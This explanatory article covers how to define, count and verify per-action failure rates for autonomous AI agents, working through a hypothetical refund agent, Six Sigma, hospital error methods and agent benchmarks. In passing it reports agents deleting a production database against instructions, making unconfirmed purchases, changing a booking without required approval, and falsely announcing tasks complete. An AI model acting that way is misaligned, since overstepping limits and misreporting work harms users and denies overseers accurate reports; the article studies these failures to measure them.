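# Setting and verifying per-action failure rates for autonomous agents

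## What a per-action failure rate is

A per-action failure rate measures how often an autonomous AI agent gets a single step wrong. It is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by the number of occasions on which that kind of failure could have happened. Manufacturers have used similar statistics to control quality since the 1920s. Companies now let agents built on language models issue payments, edit databases and send email, and some engineers would like to hold those agents to similar rates. It is not clear, however, that such a rate means the same thing for an agent as for a production line.

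### Agents, actions and trajectories

A language model takes in text and generates more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and runs tools for it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent this way. A tool can be anything a program can call, such as a database query or a payment service.

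*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual agent loop. The model receives its standing instructions and the user's task, then generates one or more tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments, such as an order number or an amount of money. The scaffold runs the calls and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates either more calls or a final answer.

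An action is one step by which the agent affects or queries something outside itself, usually a tool call. A consequential action changes something outside the agent, for example by moving money, deleting a file or sending a message. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's steps on one task. Bjarnason and colleagues write it as one string in which the model's output alternates with the tools' responses. The model generates each step from the whole string so far, so a bad lookup at step three is still part of the input at step four.

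In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 500,000 refund cases a year and makes 20 tool calls per case. Eighteen of the calls only read information, such as the order, the delivery record and the returns policy. The other two change records, and one of them pays the refund. The agent therefore makes 10 million tool calls a year, including 1 million record changes, of which 500,000 are refunds. Twenty calls per case is a moderate figure. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran made about 31 calls per task, while the harder office tasks in Yagubyan's study took about three.

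### Why the same case can come out differently

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software serving the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

Yagubyan ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The order of tool calls was fairly consistent across the 1,140 runs. Pairs of runs on the same task scored 0.87 on average, where 1 means an identical sequence. The arguments were less consistent, scoring 0.69. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, since many were harmless, such as a search worded differently. This finding is less reassuring for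 the refund agent, because the refund amount is also an argument.

A model can still give different outputs for the same input at temperature zero, and Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

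Horace He sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When he replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix slows the model. In a separate speed test, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

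A difference of one word can decide whether an agent completes its task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One agent, at temperature zero, solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. On one task, two runs of the same model had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

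Later work has found the same problem. In *MemCode* (2026), one system at temperature zero answered 1,199 of 1,540 questions correctly in one run and 1,210 in another. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) cites server-side batching as one reason single runs are not enough. GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

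So one correct refund in a test does not show that the agent will always get even that case right, and it makes more sense to ask how often it does. A rate would still be useful if the agent were perfectly repeatable, because it would meet customers' messages that nobody had tested and get some share of them wrong. Repeatability makes failures easier to find, but it does not make them rarer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random just as often. A per-action failure rate cannot distinguish them either.

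### Failures over opportunities

The definition is:

failure rate = failures of a defined kind ÷ opportunities for that kind of failure

An opportunity for error is one occasion on which the failure could occur. If the failure is "paid the wrong amount", the refund agent has 500,000 opportunities a year rather than 10 million, because looking up an order doesn't involve a payment.

A per-action failure rate can mean the share of actions that failed in a particular set of trials or the underlying probability that an action will fail. A target applies to the underlying probability, which nobody can observe directly, so testers have to estimate it from the failures they count in trials.

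Engineers write the same rate in several ways. "Nines" count the nines in the success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. DPMO, or defects per million opportunities, is the failure rate multiplied by a million. If 50 of the year's 500,000 refunds were wrong, the failure rate would be 0.01%, which is four nines or 100 DPMO.

| Success rate | Nines | DPMO | Wrong refunds a year, out of 500,000 | Wrong tool calls a year, out of 10 million |
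|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 99.99966% | about 5.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 34 |

The odd figure in the last row comes from Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola in the 1980s. In its history of the method, Purdue University credits Motorola engineer Bill Smith with measuring defects per million opportunities (DPMO) and settling on 3.4 as the target. It also describes 3.4 DPMO as "a six sigma deviation from the mean", a common description that is wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

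Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average. Suppose a machine cuts axles, the lengths follow a bell curve, and the buyer accepts any axle within six standard deviations of the intended length. If the average stays exactly on target, about 2 axles in a billion fall outside the limits, by the figures in NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. To get 3.4 in a million, the nearer limit has to be only 4.5 standard deviations away. The trade website iSixSigma traces the missing 1.5 to Motorola's experience that processes drift over time. The programme therefore assumes that the average will wander 1.5 standard deviations towards one of the limits:

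DPMO = 1,000,000 × (1 − Φ(6 − 1.5)) ≈ 3.4

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average.

Very little of this applies to refunds. A refund is either right or wrong, so it has no measurement that varies around a target and no distance to a limit that can be counted in sigmas. There is also no reason to expect an agent to drift by the amount Motorola allowed for. Anyone can still set 3.4 DPMO as a target for an agent, but the manufacturing reasons for that number don't apply. For the refund agent, it would mean fewer than two wrong refunds a year, and whether that is too strict or too lax depends on what a wrong refund costs.

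Statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, also provides a way to monitor a rate over time. It compares a process's current output with limits calculated from its past output, usually on a control chart. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for something that has changed.

### Why people want the number

Much of the current talk of nines comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that getting from a demo to a product is a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the count. He said the same applies to production software, where one mistake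 can expose millions of people's data.

This is one engineer's impression, not a measured law, but suppose it holds for the refund agent. Going from one nine to two would prevent 45,000 wrong refunds a year, while going from four to five would take the same effort and prevent only 45. The company would want to know how many nines its agent has reached and how many are enough.

Others have since applied the idea to agents in business. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel described how each extra nine of per-step reliability would affect a ten-step workflow, where errors compound, and urged companies to set measurable reliability targets. The developers of the Six Sigma Agent claim that their system achieves 3.4 DPMO.

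Another, less commercial reason to measure failures per action is that a single action can do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues list cases of this: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase that its user had not confirmed. An average success rate over whole tasks doesn't distinguish a deleted database from a formatting slip. Older safety-critical fields treat severe failures separately. The US aviation regulator, for instance, has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An agent's developers could not simply copy that target, because it covers a single kind of failure and is measured per hour rather than per action.

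### What a defect rate takes for granted

A defect rate means what it appears to mean only if the opportunities for failure are well defined, the failures are independent (or their dependence is known), and the process is stable. A well-run factory can usually meet all three conditions, but each is in doubt for an agent.

A circuit board's design fixes the number of solder joints, so an inspector can count the opportunities for failure before anyone solders them, but an agent's own output determines how many tool calls it makes. If the refund agent started looking up every order five times, its failures per tool call would go down without any benefit to customers. Some failures also fall outside any count that people would think to make. For example, a count of the purchases that Operator was supposed to make would have left out the one that its user never confirmed.

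Independence matters because all 500,000 refund cases go through the same model with the same instructions. If the model misreads one clause of the returns policy, it will probably misread it in every case where the clause comes up, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the refund agent's rate is 10 DPMO, or five wrong refunds in an average year. If the failures are independent, fewer than one year in ten thousand will have more than 15 wrong refunds. But an agent that makes no mistakes for 99 years and then gets 500 refunds wrong in the hundredth also averages five a year. The two agents have the same failure rate, but a company would prepare for them very differently. Mungel gives a more everyday example, in which a login service or a connector goes down and every workflow that relies on it fails at once. Such outages will cause most failures unless engineers harden the shared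 parts.

The process must also be stable. NIST's handbook compares a process with its specification only once the process is stable, and it notes that "in control" means only that a process is predictable. The results may still be consistently bad. An agent can become a different process overnight if the provider replaces the model or a colleague rewords the instructions. The customers can change too, for example when word spreads that a certain kind of complaint always gets a refund. Motorola's allowance of 1.5 sigma was for a process that drifts slightly but remains the same process. A new model is a different process, so the old failure rate may not apply to it.

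## Choosing the unit: what counts as an opportunity for error

Suppose that 50 of the refund agent's 500,000 refunds in a year are seriously wrong. Its failure rate is then 100 per million refunds. If the agent also changes a million records and makes 10 million tool calls that year, the same 50 failures amount to 50 per million record changes, or 5 per million tool calls. All three rates are correct, but the last is close to the Six Sigma target of 3.4 per million.

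"The denominator defines the question", according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses self-driving cars as its example. A count of crashes is not an estimate of risk until someone adds the number of miles driven. An agent has several possible equivalents of the mile. (The token figure below assumes that the agent generates 4,000 tokens per case.)

| Unit | Units a year | 50 wrong refunds, per million units |
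|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 billion | 0.025 |
| Tool call | 10 million | 5 |
| Consequential action (record change) | 1 million | 50 |
| Refund | 500,000 | 100 |
| Task (refund case) | 500,000 | 100 |
| Hour of operation | 8,760 | about 5,700 |

### Denominator management

Mikel Harry, who helped develop Six Sigma at Motorola, called this problem "denominator management" in a column for iSixSigma. His example is a resistor with two leads, each soldered to a circuit board. The test is to pull on each lead, so there are two chances to fail, and if one lead comes loose the rate is 1/2. But the solder holds each lead at both the top and the bottom of the board, so a manager could claim four joints and report 1/4. Counting the leads and the holes as well gives eight opportunities and a rate of 1/8, a quarter of the original rate, although the resistor is no better soldered. Harry's remedy is to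 list the ways a product can fail, count the real chances of each, and add them up.

The refund agent's developers could do the same thing by accident. If they told it to reread the order after every step, it might make 40 calls per case instead of 20. The rate would then fall from 5 to 2.5 per million calls, which beats Six Sigma, even if the same 50 refunds were still wrong. Removing ten pointless lookups from the original 20 calls per case would double the rate.

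The choice of unit also affects the 3.4 DPMO reported in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* counts "atomic actions", which include reasoning steps, such as comparing or summarising, that involve no tool call. It does so because the system takes a vote among several models at every such step. But the figure is not comparable with 3.4 wrong payments per million payments. If a refund took 20 atomic actions and an error in any of them spoiled it, 3.4 DPMO would mean about 68 wrong refunds per million.

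A contributor to the practitioners' forum Benchmark Six Sigma warns that defects per million opportunities (DPMO) can be manipulated unless everyone first agrees on what counts as an opportunity. The contributor adds that customers often prefer to know the share of items that were defective. That measure is stricter because it counts each item only once, however many opportunities the item has.

### From tokens to tasks

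A token is rarely right or wrong by itself, so tokens are a poor unit for counting errors, even though they are easy to count and are where the randomness enters. For example, one wrong digit in a refund amount is a failure, but the eight "New York City" responses in Horace He's experiment are not. A rate per token would also make models that reason at greater length look more reliable.

A tool call is a better candidate. The agent's log records every call, so counting them takes no judgement. But failed calls are only weakly related to failed tasks. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit API errors at comparable rates in the office tasks it completed and those it failed on the ServiceNow platform. It usually recovered from a bad call. Tasks can also fail when many of the calls are correct. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) examined 473 failed runs on τ²-bench,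 a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 67% of them the agent had made more than half of the required calls correctly, but only 7% ended with the environment in the correct state.

Counting only consequential actions excludes lookups and keeps the unit closest to the harm, but the mistake that leads to the harm often happens much earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looked for the step at which coding agents lost the task in 47 failed runs. That step was a read 81% of the time and an edit only 6% of the time, largely because reads made up 75% of all steps. The gap between mistake and harm hardly matters for setting a tolerable rate, because a misread returns policy does no harm until the agent acts on it. It matters a lot when repairing the agent, since developers who examine only consequential actions, such as payments, will often miss the original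 mistake.

The customer cares about the whole task, and nobody can inflate the number of tasks by adding steps. But a per-task failure rate combines wrong payments and badly worded emails in one figure, and a rate measured on 20-call cases is a poor guide to cases that take 200 calls. The refund agent has the same failure rate per task and per refund because each case contains one refund. An agent that handled five orders per case would have two different rates.

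### Per demand and per hour

Safety engineers have long used two kinds of rate. An emergency shutdown valve does nothing until someone needs it, so engineers state the probability that it fails on demand. An aircraft's flight controls work throughout the flight, so engineers state failures per hour. Rabanser and colleagues list targets of both kinds side by side in their survey of safety-critical fields: a probability of dangerous failure for industrial safety systems, and a rate per flight hour for aircraft. Nobody can say which is stricter without knowing how often the demands come:

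failures per hour = failures per demand × demands per hour

The refund agent pays about 57 refunds an hour, and 1 in 10,000 is wrong. That comes to 0.0057 wrong refunds an hour, or roughly one a week. If the retailer's business doubled, the rate per refund would stay the same, but there would be about two wrong refunds a week. The finance department needs the weekly figure, but a developer comparing two versions of the agent needs the rate per refund, because the weekly figure also depends on the retailer's sales.

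Some agents have no obvious demands to count. An agent that watches servers for faults all day can fail at any moment by missing one, so hours are a sensible unit for it. Hours are a poor unit for most other agents, because the work done in an hour depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how many copies of the agent are running.

### Refunds that never happened

All of these units miss cases where the agent wrongly turns a customer away. There is no payment to count, so these cases are recorded as neither an opportunity nor a failure.

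Hospital researchers met this problem decades ago in studying medication errors. They follow nurses and compare each dose with the doctor's order, but a count of doses given would leave out forgotten doses. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual denominator, called the total opportunity for errors. It can be defined as all doses ordered plus any unordered doses given, or as all doses given plus all doses omitted. The totals are identical because nurses either gave or omitted every dose that a doctor ordered. *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system* adds the useful condition that a dose counts only if the observer could tell whether it was right. It also counts each opportunity as failed or not, however many errors it contains. Berdot and colleagues instead counted every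 error separately, and in two studies the errors outnumbered the observations, so they had to cap the rate at 100%.

The hospital method can give a very different failure rate for refunds. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 of the 500,000 customers and pays the other 499,000, with 50 of those payments wrong. The failure rate per payment is still about 100 per million. Counting the wrong refusals in both the numerator and the denominator, as the hospital method does, gives 1,050 errors in 500,000 cases, or 2,100 per million. The agent could even lower the per-payment rate by refusing every customer whose case looked difficult.

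Human reliability analysis, which engineers use to estimate how often operators of nuclear plants and similar systems make mistakes, uses the same basic formula of errors divided by opportunities for error. It also treats omissions separately from wrong actions. Its practitioners often struggle to count the opportunities, because a plant investigates when someone turns the wrong valve but doesn't record how often someone turns the right one. An agent's log makes opportunities for wrong actions easy to count, but it doesn't help with omissions, which require a list of what the agent should have done. In a hospital, the doctor's orders provide that list, while a retailer has to work out from its returns policy who was owed a refund.

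An omission is hard to assign to a particular step, even after someone has noticed it. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the labels for runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, place omission failures at the end of the run. No other position would be better, because the missing step could have come at many points.

In some cases, the agent should investigate and then not act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark in which 175 of the 656 cases are of this kind. An agent that stops before finishing the investigation fails the case, even though it has done no damage. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, between 22% and 63% of runs on these cases stopped too early.

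Without such cases, a low error rate can be meaningless. If 50 of the retailer's 500,000 customers were not entitled to a refund, an agent that paid everyone without reading anything would make 50 wrong refunds, or 100 per million. That is the same rate as the agent in the example, yet it would have failed every time it should have refused. So the retailer needs two rates: the share of cases with no refund due in which the agent paid one, and the share of cases with a refund due in which the agent withheld it.

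### Sequences, retries and context

Some harm comes from steps that are each correct. Suppose a customer with a $100 order gets a $30 credit for late delivery, then $40 for a scratch, then a full refund when the item comes back. The retailer has paid out $170, but each payment follows the policy, so a count of wrong payments would not include any of them. The retailer has to define failure for the whole order, as paying out more than the customer spent, and measure failures per order. For fraud spread over many orders, the unit might have to be the customer.

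Sampling single calls will miss failures that arise only from a combination of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million calls from the company's public API, but acknowledges that it could not reconstruct how individual actions combined into longer sequences.

When the payment service times out and the agent tries again, it makes more sense to count the intended payment once than to count each attempt. Counting attempts would lower the failure rate of an agent with a bad connection, because each retry would add an opportunity. The payment counts as an error if the customer ends up with the wrong amount. The hospital classification works this way, counting a duplicate dose as a wrong-dose error. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeated writes that take effect twice from those that the agent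 repeats without checking but that do no harm. A retailer could include the duplicates in its failure rate and track the harmless unchecked retries as near misses.

The hardest cases are actions whose wrongness depends on context. A call that refunds $49.99 can be right for one charge and wrong for another, so the opportunity is the call together with the situation, including what the agent had found out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step only on the evidence available at the time. Lin and colleagues are stricter. If an agent reads $49.99 from one charge and refunds a different charge for the same amount, they fail the run because the refund is correct but unsupported.

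Their results show how much a conditional denominator can change a rate. On the 131 cases that called for a single action, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code succeeded 60.3% of the time. When it acted after gathering all the required evidence, it succeeded 100% of the time. Both figures are useful, and together they show that acting too soon was the problem, which happened in 39% of the runs where it tried to act. A vendor who published only the second figure would be using a denominator that excludes nearly all the failures.

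### Separate rates for separate kinds of action

Published data suggest that an agent's actions don't all matter about equally, which makes a single rate more misleading. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

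If 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible actions, the agent could get 1% of those wrong, make no other mistakes, and have 80 failures per million calls, which is better than four nines (99.99%) reliability.

The 0.8% describes the average call, not the average agent, because sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also could not tell whether actions were real or simulated. For the refund agent, 5% of calls pay out money.

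Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, instead classified 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that modify something made up 36% of the tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because a modification such as a file edit is usually easy to reverse, and a developer may download a tool and hardly use it. Neither study can replace a count from a company's own logs.

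Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would bury rare, severe harm. The same reasoning favours a separate failure rate for each class of action. A company could set up the classes like this:

1. List operations, not tools. One payment tool may both look up a balance and send money, and a browser can do almost anything, so the class should depend on what a particular call does.
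2. Separate reads from changes. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe optional labels that help here, stating whether a tool is read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The defaults are cautious: an unlabelled tool counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. Labels from an untrusted server prove nothing. Reads of private data deserve their own class, since showing medical records to the wrong person is harmful and changes no record.
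3. For each change, ask who could undo it, how quickly and at what cost.
4. Split the classes again where the size of the harm depends on the arguments, as with a $10 refund and a $2,000 one.
5. For each class, write down what counts as one opportunity. Include occasions when the agent should have acted and didn't, and count retries of one intended action once. Add separate rates for harms that arise only over a whole order or customer.
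6. Fix these definitions before counting anything, and publish the two counts along with the rate.

For the refund agent, the simplest version has three classes:

| Class | Example | Opportunities a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Looking up a delivery record | 9 million |
| Changes that staff can undo | Marking an order as returned | 500,000 |
| Changes that need the customer's cooperation to undo | Paying a refund | 500,000 cases, whether or not the agent pays |

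All 50 wrong refunds fall in the third class, so extra lookups can't lower its failure rate. Dividing the classes further would leave fewer opportunities for error in each. If only 200 refunds a year exceeded $2,000, the retailer could go for years without a failure among them and still have little idea of their failure rate.

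## Deciding what counts as a failure and how well failures are detected

The figure of 50 wrong refunds a year in the refund agent example is an assumption. A real retailer would have to find those 50 among 500,000 refunds, which requires a definition of a wrong refund and a way to check for one. Both introduce errors, which can easily be more common than the failures themselves when only 1 refund in 10,000 is wrong.

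### A definition that two people apply alike

"The agent paid the wrong amount" sounds clear, but reviewers would soon disagree about a refund that staff corrected the same afternoon, or one that rested on a customer's lie. A more usable definition would be:

A refund is wrong if, when the agent closes the case, it has paid a total different from the amount due or sent any of the money to someone other than the customer. The amount due is the refund required by that day's returns policy, based on the retailer's records when the case closes. Later corrections by staff do not change whether the refund counts as wrong.

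Under this definition, a duplicate payment counts as a failure but a successful lie does not, although the retailer loses money in both cases. Wrong refusals need a separate definition.

Severity grades stop trivial errors from swamping the count. The retailer could grade each wrong refund by the harm that would normally follow if nobody stepped in:

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Off by less than $5 | Postage four cents short |
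| Serious | Off by $5 or more, but less than $2,000 | Full refund for an item the customer kept |
| Severe | Off by $2,000 or more, or money sent to the wrong person | Refund paid to another customer's card |

The 50 wrong refunds in the example count only serious and severe errors. If a rounding bug also made 3,000 refunds a few cents short, a rate that combined all the errors would rise from 100 per million to 6,100.

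Two reviewers can test the definition by grading the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Percentage agreement is a poor measure of how consistent their grades are. If each reviewer flagged 50 of the 500,000 refunds and they had none in common, they would still agree on 99.98% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. A simpler measure is the share of cases flagged by either reviewer that were flagged by both. The test set should contain plenty of borderline cases, and the reviewers should rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.

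Even experts applying their usual standards disagree a lot. In a study from March 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know where the patches came from, accepted only 68%. But they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over minor issues. Grading failures by severity would separate these from real defects.

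### Checking the call, the records or the whole run

Three ways of checking for failures often produce different results. The easiest is to check whether each tool call was valid, whether the agent had permission to make it, and whether it returned an error. A final-state check compares the records after the run with what they should contain. In a trajectory review, a person or another model reads the whole log.

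The largest comparison comes from ThinkingBox, a test environment built at Microsoft. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to run agents 20 times on each of 507 business workflows, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A second model played the customer. After each run, a program compared the database with the correct final state and checked for changes the agent should not have made. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of the 18 models, at 66.5% of runs, but it passed only 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times.

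For 12 of the models, Li and colleagues also asked how many failures a weaker check would have missed. Of 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed. In 67% of those failures, the agent had changed at least one record, received no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that indicated the task was complete. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

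A stricter check on calls would not solve this. About 80% of the failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty lookup from which the agent never recovered, so flagging every error would catch more of them. But it would also flag some successful runs, since those contained tool errors too in the ServiceNow results. Requiring calls to follow a fixed order could also reject successful runs, because an agent that reads the support ticket before the booking may still finish the job correctly.

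Final-state checks require someone to specify the correct outcome. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. One model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs and told the traveller it was done. The check caught this because the test's designers had specified that the booking should stay unchanged. Li and colleagues left out tasks with several defensible outcomes, but a retailer has to handle such requests. It also doesn't have known correct outcomes for its 500,000 live cases. It can still check some things automatically, such as whether refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid.

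An agent can also behave badly and still reach the right final state. On 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, nothing checks the agent's closing message, so an agent could refund the right amount, tell the customer a different amount, and pass. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reviewed 424 trajectories from τ²-bench and found rule violations that outcome-only scoring had missed.

Trajectory review finds more problems, but not all of them are failures. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines 11 classes of process defect for coding agents, including repeated steps, overlong chains of calls and outdated text left in the model's input. It also records exemptions, since running a test twice, for example, is sometimes sensible. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 cases, and a third settled disagreements. Most of these defects waste effort without harming anyone. Identifying them can help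 developers find out why an agent fails, but including them in the refund agent's failure rate would count many correct refunds as failures.

Software tests are a kind of final-state check, and they can miss many problems. In METR's study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some rejections were for style, but others were for code that didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The tests rarely rejected valid patches; METR found this on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion of passing patches that maintainers would reject may differ for current models.

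Two teams can run the same check and report different rates if they treat system errors differently. Li and colleagues count API errors and other system errors as failed runs. The version of ThinkingBox described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* counts infrastructure failures separately. A developer comparing models would want them separate, but the cause doesn't matter to a customer whose refund never arrived.

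### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. In the worst case, where every error made the correct outcome count as a failure, a perfect agent would score 52%, a measured failure rate of 480,000 per million tasks. But some errors in an answer key don't affect the score, and others let wrong answers pass, which lowers the measured failure rate.

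Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the same wrong reference answer is used every time. If correct runs of just one task are always graded as failures, the measured failure rate on a 50-task benchmark can't fall below 2%, which is 200 times the refund agent's rate. Testers can remove false failures by checking every recorded failure by hand. False passes are harder to remove because testers have no reason to check runs recorded as passes.

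### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Reading 500,000 refund logs by hand is expensive, so a retailer would probably have a language model judge them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct ones. Among 10,000 refunds, one is wrong and 9,999 are right:

flags = 0.9 × 1 + 0.005 × 9,999 ≈ 51

About one of the 51 flags is a real failure. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 5,100 per million instead of the true 100.

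If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good actions that it wrongly flags. The share of all actions that it flags, *q*, is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge flags bad actions more often than good ones. In the example, (0.00509 − 0.005) ÷ (0.9 − 0.005) gives 0.0001, the true failure rate.

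METR applies a version of the same correction to allow for inconsistent maintainers. It divides the share of a model's patches that maintainers accept by 68%, the share of known good patches that they accept, so 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected share would be (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or about 41%.

The correction works well when failures are common. For rare failures, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny mistake about *f* ruins the result. If the retailer believes that the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of good refunds, and the true failure rate is 100 per million, it gets these estimates:

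| Judge's actual false-flag rate | Flags per 10,000 refunds | Corrected failure rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49% | 49.9 | −12 |
| 0.50% | 50.9 | 100 |
| 0.51% | 51.9 | 212 |

To measure the false-flag rate *f* with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the retailer would need about 500,000 refunds already known to be correct. Even knowing *f* exactly would not be enough, because the judge would wrongly flag about 2,500 refunds a year, and that number would typically vary by about 50 by chance, more than the 45 real failures the judge catches.

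It makes more sense to use the judge as a filter and have people check the roughly seven refunds it flags each day. If they confirmed 45 failures in a year, the retailer could divide by 0.9 and estimate 50. The reviewers would have to be careful, because wrongly upholding 1% of the false flags would add another 25 to the confirmed count.

Li and colleagues tried something similar on the simulated customers in ThinkingBox. Two language-model judges checked 19,390 customer messages for claims that the task did not support, debated their disagreements, and flagged 6.3% of the messages. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 that the judges had passed. One upheld 32 of the flags and the other 30, so by their standards nearly half were false alarms. Neither found an error in the 60 passed messages, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.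 At that rate, the judges would have missed roughly 1,100 errors across all the messages they passed, nearly as many as they flagged.

Missed failures are even harder to measure for the refund agent. The judge misses five a year, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged refunds would probably contain none of them. The retailer could plant known errors and count how many the judge catches, but the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones. If the judge and the agent use the same model, they may also misread the same clause of the returns policy, and the judge would then approve the resulting error each time the agent repeated it.

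Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine an automated judge with a small amount of human labelling. The judge labels every case, people label a random sample, and the average difference between their labels on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall rate. This removes the judge's bias without separate estimates of *s* and *f*. But with 2,000 human-labelled refunds, the standard error would be about 1,600 per million, 16 times the true rate of 100 per million. He et al. instead turned their detectors' scores into probabilities. This reduced the average gap between the stated risk and the actual frequency of defects from 23 to 14 percentage points, which is still far too large for a rate of 0.01%.

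### How factories test their inspectors

Manufacturers check their instruments before trusting a defect rate, a practice called measurement-system analysis. To test a gauge, several people each measure the same parts several times. The analysis separates repeatability (how much one person's readings vary) from reproducibility (how much readings differ between people). For pass/fail inspection, inspectors repeatedly judge a mixture of good, bad and borderline parts without knowing which is which. A retailer could test its judge the same way, using refunds whose correct verdicts are already known.

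The method transfers well to agents, but the usual standards are too loose. Under the US car industry's manual on measurement systems, an inspector is acceptable if they miss up to 2% of bad parts and reject up to 5% of good ones. Flagging 5% of good refunds as failures would produce 500 false alarms for every real failure.

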